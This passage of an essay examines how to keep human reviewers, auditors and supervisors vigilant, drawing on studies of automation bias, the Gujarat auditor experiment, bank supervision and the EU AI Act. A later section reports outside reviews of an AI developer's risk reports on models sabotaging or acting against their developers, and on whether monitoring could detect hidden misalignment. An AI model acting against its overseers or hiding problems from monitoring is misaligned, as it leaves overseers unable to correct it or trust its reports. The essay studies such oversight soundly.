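Later results are mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the trial with heart sounds, recording a judgement first did not improve physicians' accuracy, because they abandoned correct answers when a failing system gave different ones.

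People can therefore hold on to a first answer too stubbornly or give it up too easily. In both cases, it is useful to know that a person working alone disagreed with the model. An organisation could send such disagreements to someone else, who sees both answers without knowing which came from the model. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) uses a related safeguard for firearms evidence, in which a second analyst examines the evidence without knowing what the first one found.

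Judging an item independently takes longer than checking the model's answer, and for some work it is impractical. Nobody will write 700 lines of code by hand to compare them with an agent's version. It may be enough to judge a sample of items independently. If an ordinary check takes four minutes, adding a 20-minute independent judgement on one item in 20 raises the average time per item to five minutes. The sample also shows how well reviewers perform without the model, so the organisation can see whether they are losing their skills.

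### Rotation and dissent

Breaks and changes of task are the natural remedy for fatigue and for fading attention in dull work. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which airport screeners with a high workload became worse at detecting projected threats after ten minutes. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Most companies couldn't rotate model reviewers that often, but they could limit how many approvals a reviewer gives in a row. This limit should help most where catch rates are clearly lower at the end of a session than at the start.

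Slower rotation, over months, brings in a new validator who may question an assumption that the previous one had stopped noticing, and who is less attached to past approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between versions of a task with and without AI, which would keep their skills in use. Newcomers know less, however, as did the new chief risk officer at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2012. Having the old and new reviewers overlap would help, although the old one may pass on their habits. There seems to be no good trial of rotation over months for people who oversee models.

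Coney advises banks to appoint an "AI skeptic" each week to look for errors that reviewers have missed. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, suggest that this may help less than hoped. They compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which one member was assigned to argue for it. Real dissent led people to think of more and better solutions. With an assigned dissenter, people tended to produce more arguments for what they already believed. They may take an objection less seriously when they know the speaker has to object to something.

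Appointed sceptics can still be useful for checking numbers. Nemeth's groups were discussing opinions, whereas a model sceptic can find a wrong number, which is wrong whatever the sceptic's motives. For questions of judgement, such as whether a model's assumptions still hold, a bank would do better to find someone who actually doubts the model, perhaps a validator who opposed its approval or a lender who used to do the work by hand. Such people will speak up only if their careers don't suffer for it, and the bank has to be willing to act when they are right. Protecting dissent might help reviewers who lack power, for whom rotation and training do little.

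### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose a much more demanding check for AI companies, in which researchers have to show that they understand the work they have approved. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and studies the code, experiments and records without telling the researchers responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice, so they can't learn it all beforehand. There, the researchers explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest limiting the meeting to about 90 minutes.

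Someone on the team must know each important aspect of the work, but no one person has to know everything. The team should understand the design, the code and the process in depth, and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain the model's behaviour beyond what the field knows. If there is a serious gap in its understanding, the team fails, and the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap. After repeated failures, a department would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals are supposed to face no penalty, and teams can appeal.

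The number of audits determines what the company can learn. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With 17 audits a quarter and a failure rate of 25%, the chance that at least one audit fails is over 99%. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is about 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. The proposal is therefore suited to finding a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss one neglected project.

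The audit is useful because it doesn't require anyone to find an error. A team with a perfect record can still fail to explain its own code, so the audit works even when the model is too reliable for catch rates to be informative. It directly addresses a lack of skill or information, and it may also discourage people from saving effort, because they know they might have to explain the work.

But Bodkin and colleagues report no trial, so it is unclear whether auditors could tell real understanding from a fluent account, or whether teams that pass the audit let fewer errors through. People can understand a design well and still miss a wrong digit. The auditors would also need to be about as expert as the researchers, who are scarce and expensive. A company in a hurry would be tempted to pass doubtful cases, because a failed audit delays a release. A small trial would be fairly easy to run.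 A company could audit a random half of its projects, plant subtle flaws in all of them, and see whether the audited teams catch more.

### Relying less on attention

All the measures so far are meant to make people review better. An organisation can also arrange the work so that less depends on reviewers' attention at any one moment.

#### Fewer and cheaper checks

One way to keep reviewers effective is to ask them for fewer reviews and choose those reviews better. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a design for submarine crews who have to review security alerts along with their other duties. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth and nearby traffic, and hold back minor alerts when the crew is overloaded. Because this could itself make crews complacent, the system would log everything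 it held back and regularly make the crew review a random sample. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested the design.

Random checks matter because any method of choosing cases has blind spots. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food-assistance programme, where some states make too many payment errors. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brings 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raises that to 25. If the AI flags all of them, the numbers rise to 21 and 27. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well people correct errors, but ordinary review helps most when the AI is worse than its users think.

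Making each check quicker may achieve more than asking people to try harder. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks until further checking costs more than it saves. The share of drafts that go out with an error is then

search time ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it),

with everything in minutes. If it takes an average of five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with it later, that share is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The model's own error rate doesn't appear in the formula. A better model saves the reviewer time but lets just as many errors through, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops being worthwhile. If links from each figure to its source halved the search time, the share would fall to about 0.42%. This depends on simplifying assumptions, among them that reviewers weigh costs correctly, but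 it is a good argument for spending money on tools that make errors easy to find.

#### Random deep checks

In a random deep check, an expert takes a few outputs that reviewers have already approved and examines them thoroughly, with no time pressure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar, in which AI companies would record the defects in AI-generated work, how serious they were, how long they went unnoticed and what review the work had received.

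Deep checks also let the company estimate the catch rate for real errors, which seeded errors can't do. Suppose reviewers find eight errors in 1,000 outputs, and an expert then finds three more in a random 300 of the 992 they approved. That suggests about ten errors among all the approved outputs, so the reviewers caught about eight of 18, or 44%. With only three errors in the sample, the true rate could be from about 22% to 80%. The company would have to combine several months of checks, and compare the result with the catch rate for seeded errors, before drawing firm conclusions. The expert may also miss errors, which would make the estimate too high.

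#### Approvals that expire

Approval to use a model normally lasts until someone objects, so the model stays in use if nobody is paying attention. If approval expires instead, someone has to renew it. It makes more sense for approval to expire not only on a set date but also after events that weaken the evidence behind it, such as a vendor's update, a new type of customer or a tenfold rise in volume.

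Renewal could become another formality, like the yearly bank reviews that could simply affirm earlier work. To prevent this, the company could require at least one new piece of evidence for each renewal, such as a recent deep check. It also needs a working fallback, or nobody will let an approval lapse. No trial appears to have compared expiring approvals with permanent ones, so the case for expiring approvals rests on this reasoning.

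#### Challenger models

A challenger model processes the same cases as the model in use but doesn't decide them. Suppose two models make yes-or-no lending decisions and each is wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 198 cases, and the model in use is wrong in 99 of those. A reviewer who sees only the disagreements finds an error in half of them, which makes it much easier to stay alert.

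If the two models share half their errors, they disagree in only 100 cases, and 50 errors by the model in use never reach the reviewer. A challenger built by a different team with different data should share fewer errors, but it will probably cost more. Banks should also keep comparing both models' predictions with actual outcomes.

#### Protecting the budget

Measures that keep reviewers effective won't last if the review budget depends on how many errors reviewers report. Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, told American Banker that companies will always be tempted to remove the people in the loop, because paying for both agents and people costs more. Companies can use a year with few reported errors as an excuse to do so, even though reviewers may have found little because they were hardly looking.

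A company could instead base the budget on the losses that errors could cause, and agree in advance what evidence would justify a cut. It might require a high catch rate on difficult seeds and several hundred deep checks with no serious error. In Lijo's example, it would take 352 clean drafts to show with 95% confidence that errors are rare enough to stop checking. The manager who benefits from the saving shouldn't decide whether the evidence meets the standard. Even after a justified cut, the company should keep paying for seeds and random deep checks, because otherwise it won't know when to increase the budget again.

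## Supervisors, outside auditors and the law

A company can set strict conditions for cutting its review budget and then waive them when the saving looks attractive. Supervisors and outside auditors can make this harder because they don't share in the saving. But they need good incentives too, and they may find it hard to keep looking for problems in a company that hasn't had any.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

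The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Highly polluting factories had to hire a certified auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

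The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different system. They assigned each one a random auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more than the least accurate ones.

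Near the end of the experiment, the engineers made the same back-checks at factories under both systems:

| | Factory pays its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings above the legal limit | 44% | 39% |
| Auditors' readings above the legal limit | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The last row, calculated from the published results, is in effect the auditors' catch rate. It assumes that auditors rarely reported a violation that wasn't there. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of their boiler-dust readings as just below the legal limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

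Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully at the factories in the reformed system. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors joining that system.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and mostly at the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

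Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Suppose, for example, that a critical report would lead a client to drop an auditor, who would lose $500,000 of future work. If a back-check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a false report, the penalty for lying has to exceed $2.5 million before honesty pays. If the client can't drop the auditor, a critical report costs the auditor nothing, so a small penalty is enough.

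The results don't transfer directly to complacent oversight, because the Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings, whereas a complacent reviewer honestly misses an error. Random assignment and central payment would do little for a reviewer whose attention has wandered. Back-checks should help in both cases, because they measure what the reviewer missed, whatever the reason. But they are harder to do for models. An engineer can return to a factory and measure the same chimney, but no instrument can show whether a model's assumptions are sound.

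### What bank supervisors can object to

Bank supervisors don't rely on the banks they oversee for their next contract. But they need grounds to object, and in the United States those grounds have narrowed. Under SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

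An examiner reviewing the car-loan model, which has been accurate for six years, might find that the validators have copied each report from the last and that nobody has asked what would happen if unemployment rose. The bank's challenge of the model has clearly weakened, but without losses as evidence, the examiner may struggle to show that the practice is unsafe. This becomes easy to show only once borrowers start to default, when the finding is much less useful.

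The change has some merit, because a bank that fears criticism for any departure from the text may have its validators prepare documents for examiners instead of working on its riskiest models. The guidance also lets banks do little more than list and monitor immaterial models, but each bank decides which of its models are immaterial.

Britain and Canada have similar guidance with a wider reach:

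| | Who it covers | Generative AI | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Excluded | April 2026 |
| Britain, SS1/23 | Banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models | Not excluded, and a model's output may be qualitative | May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Definition of a model includes AI methods | May 2027 |

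In the British text, a supervisory statement, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for managing its model risk. That gives supervisors someone to question. The experiments on accountability suggest that this arrangement should help most if supervisors ask for an explanation before anything has gone wrong.

An American bank that uses a generative AI model to summarise loan applications therefore has no model guidance written for that tool, while a British bank doing the same probably does. Relying on a bank's own governance to fill the gap may work well if the bank already takes validation seriously, but the banks that don't are the ones that most need outside pressure.

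### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

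Article 14 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions didn't prevent it. A company could meet the requirement with a paragraph in a manual and a short course, without showing that its overseers catch any particular share of errors.

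For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each person would accept 30% of false matches. Then 9% get through if they judge independently, but 30% get through if the second person goes along with the first. The law requires the two to verify the match separately, but an inspector who sees only the signatures can't tell whether they did.

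In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. Green argued that requiring it anyway can do more harm than good. The requirement makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that sold it.

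The NaviHealth case shows how this could happen. A medical director formally ended Frances Walter's coverage, which let the company say that its algorithm didn't make the decision. Without a medical director, the insurer would have had to defend the algorithm.

Under Green's proposal, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. This standard would be hard to meet, since an agency that wanted its staff to approve an AI agent's commands, for instance, would have to explain why they would catch more of the dangerous ones than the testers, who caught 13.6%.

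In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, first published in 2023, Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible but points out that democracies have long given power to fallible people. Democracies build distrust into their institutions through, for example, limited terms of office, decisions by several people, published reasons and courts that can overturn a decision. Laux proposes similar principles for the people who oversee AI. An overseer might have to give reasons for an approval, hold the role only for a fixed period and expect someone else to examine the decision later.

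Green and Laux both want institutions to make up for the weaknesses of individuals, so they disagree less than they seem to. Green's proposal does more to stop a bad system before anyone uses it, while Laux's is more useful after years of good performance, when the evidence from the original approval is out of date. But under Laux's approach, the people who check the overseers can become complacent too. An appeals panel that has upheld the last 500 decisions has the same reasons to skim the next one as the overseer had. Publishing the results of tests with planted errors would reveal this complacency and supply the evidence Green wants.

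### Outside reviewers of AI developers

So far, AI developers have largely decided which outsiders may examine them. The best-documented example is METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

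Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

This challenge was useful even though METR and Anthropic agreed on the conclusion, because the reasons for a low risk determine how long it will stay low. If the risk is low because the safeguards are effective, the conclusion might hold for the next model too, but if it is low because the models have limited ability, the conclusion weakens with every improvement.

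Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know that a company can veto their work may soften their criticism without being asked.

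METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

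#### Reassurance from earlier models

Outside reviewers can also rely on a track record. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones.

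Both are reasonable evidence, but neither is strong. As with a vendor's updates, the relevant sample size is the number of models, and 15 releases without a severe hidden problem would still leave an upper bound of about 18% on the chance of one in the next release. Newer models can also do things that earlier ones couldn't, and whatever hides a problem might also keep it out of the record.

Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which covers the risks of Claude models. The review may help find gaps in the argument, but it can't replace a reviewer with different blind spots.

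#### Evidence that nobody else can check

METR had much better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was probably the main reason.

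Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

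That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR much as METR would otherwise have relied on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who took the conclusions seriously wanted more concrete evidence. One solution would be a back-check, in which a second group with the same access and duty of confidentiality re-examines part of the evidence and publishes only whether it agrees.

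#### Access instead of fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Gujarat. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. But METR can review a company from the inside only if the company lets it in. An auditor who may lose access after a harsh report has some of the same reasons to be lenient as one who may lose a fee.

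Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

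Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which can order a bank to change. METR can only publish, subject to whatever terms it has agreed to. The argument about independence is less decisive, because METR has repeatedly criticised the reasoning of a company whose cooperation it needs, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do that. People who understand these models well enough to challenge the developers also tend to know them, so excluding all such people might leave only independent reviewers who are easy to fool.

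Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, pays it directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest and thorough work, but the arrangement has the features that the Gujarat experiment removed. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

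Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board, could also request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so as of August, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

#### Required and promised audits

Outside review may soon depend less on invitations from developers. Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

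In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to use independent external auditors. But according to Tom's Guide, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

Requiring an auditor doesn't settle who chooses the auditor or who checks the auditor's work. Gujarat had required independent audits for more than a decade before the experiment, and auditors reported only about a third of violations. A government could copy the reformed system by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a levy on all developers. Back-checks would need some adjustment, because with six companies each audited once a year, repeating a fifth of the audits would mean only about one back-check a year. It would be better to repeat a small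 part of every audit, or to plant a flaw in each company's evidence and see whether the auditor finds it.

### Detailed rules and broad principles

Lawmakers and regulators have to decide how much of the checking to prescribe. Detailed rules are easy to enforce but also easy to satisfy without much thought. Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, and the rules, though they sound sensible, left that arrangement in place. They required audit teams to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, and they barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

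Detailed rules can also spread effort badly. Suppose a bank has 500 models and 20 validators, who each work 250 days a year. If a rule requires a full validation of every model every year, each model gets ten days of a validator's time. If the bank may use its judgement, it can spend 40 days on each of its 100 most important models and two and a half on each of the others. The second plan is probably safer, provided the bank has correctly identified its most important models.

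Principles allow the second plan, but they also allow a bank to decide after some uneventful years that only 50 models are important and that it needs only ten validators. Each decision can look reasonable, and a supervisor who objects has to dispute the bank's judgement instead of pointing to a breach.

AI companies' voluntary policies are even easier to relax. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi observes that the policy rests on flexible principles that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The policy may still influence what Anthropic does, but a company under commercial pressure can change its own policy more easily than it can change a law.

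David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, wants people to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of AI companies. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees that people determined to get round a rule will manage it, but still wants rules and laws as well. That seems right for complacency in particular. A company with a good culture can become complacent without anyone trying to evade a rule, and a fixed requirement may be the only thing that makes it check again.

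The most useful rules would probably specify what an organisation must measure and leave it free to choose how to improve the result. For instance, a supervisor could plant flaws for a bank's validators to find and require the bank to report the share they caught, without prescribing how often to validate each model. The bank could still cheat or train its validators for the test, but it couldn't satisfy the rule just by producing more reports. Neither Article 14 nor the American, British and Canadian guidance requires anything like this.

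### Supervisors in good times

Supervisors can become less vigilant when banks do well. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies in California, is an obvious test of this claim. Its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in the two years to the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed.

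In *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had rated SVB's governance as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they repeatedly noted weaknesses in how the bank managed risk. They also saw problems with its management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when the bank failed four months later.

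SVB's own model showed that the bank was taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed. In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that deposits would stay longer. This lowered the measured risk, although the bank hadn't sold or hedged anything. Ten years earlier, a new value-at-risk model had similarly brought JPMorgan's traders back within their limit. The review called SVB's change poorly supported.

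When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had noticed that it was worse than others but failed to make it change quickly enough. The satisfactory ratings fit the idea that supervisors relax when results are good, but the open findings suggest that the approval was empty more because supervisors lacked the power or willingness to object than because their attention lapsed.

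The review gives several reasons for the slow response. Congress loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then weakened its own requirements. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

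All of this may have happened because strict rules and large supervisory teams look wasteful when few banks are failing. Politics could also explain it, and the review can't separate the two explanations. Michael Barr, who led the review, took charge of supervision in 2022, so much of the policy it criticised came from his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism. Like the research on Challenger, the review also started from a failure, so it can't show how many banks with similar warnings recovered without stronger action.

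If the main weakness was how supervisors responded to warnings, sending them more would not have helped much. A finding could instead carry a deadline, after which the bank may not grow until it has fixed the problem. This restriction would apply unless supervisors decided to waive it, whereas at SVB they had to decide to act. They might still waive it, as regulators excluded three weeks of backtesting exceptions in March 2020, but someone would have to sign the waiver and give a reason.
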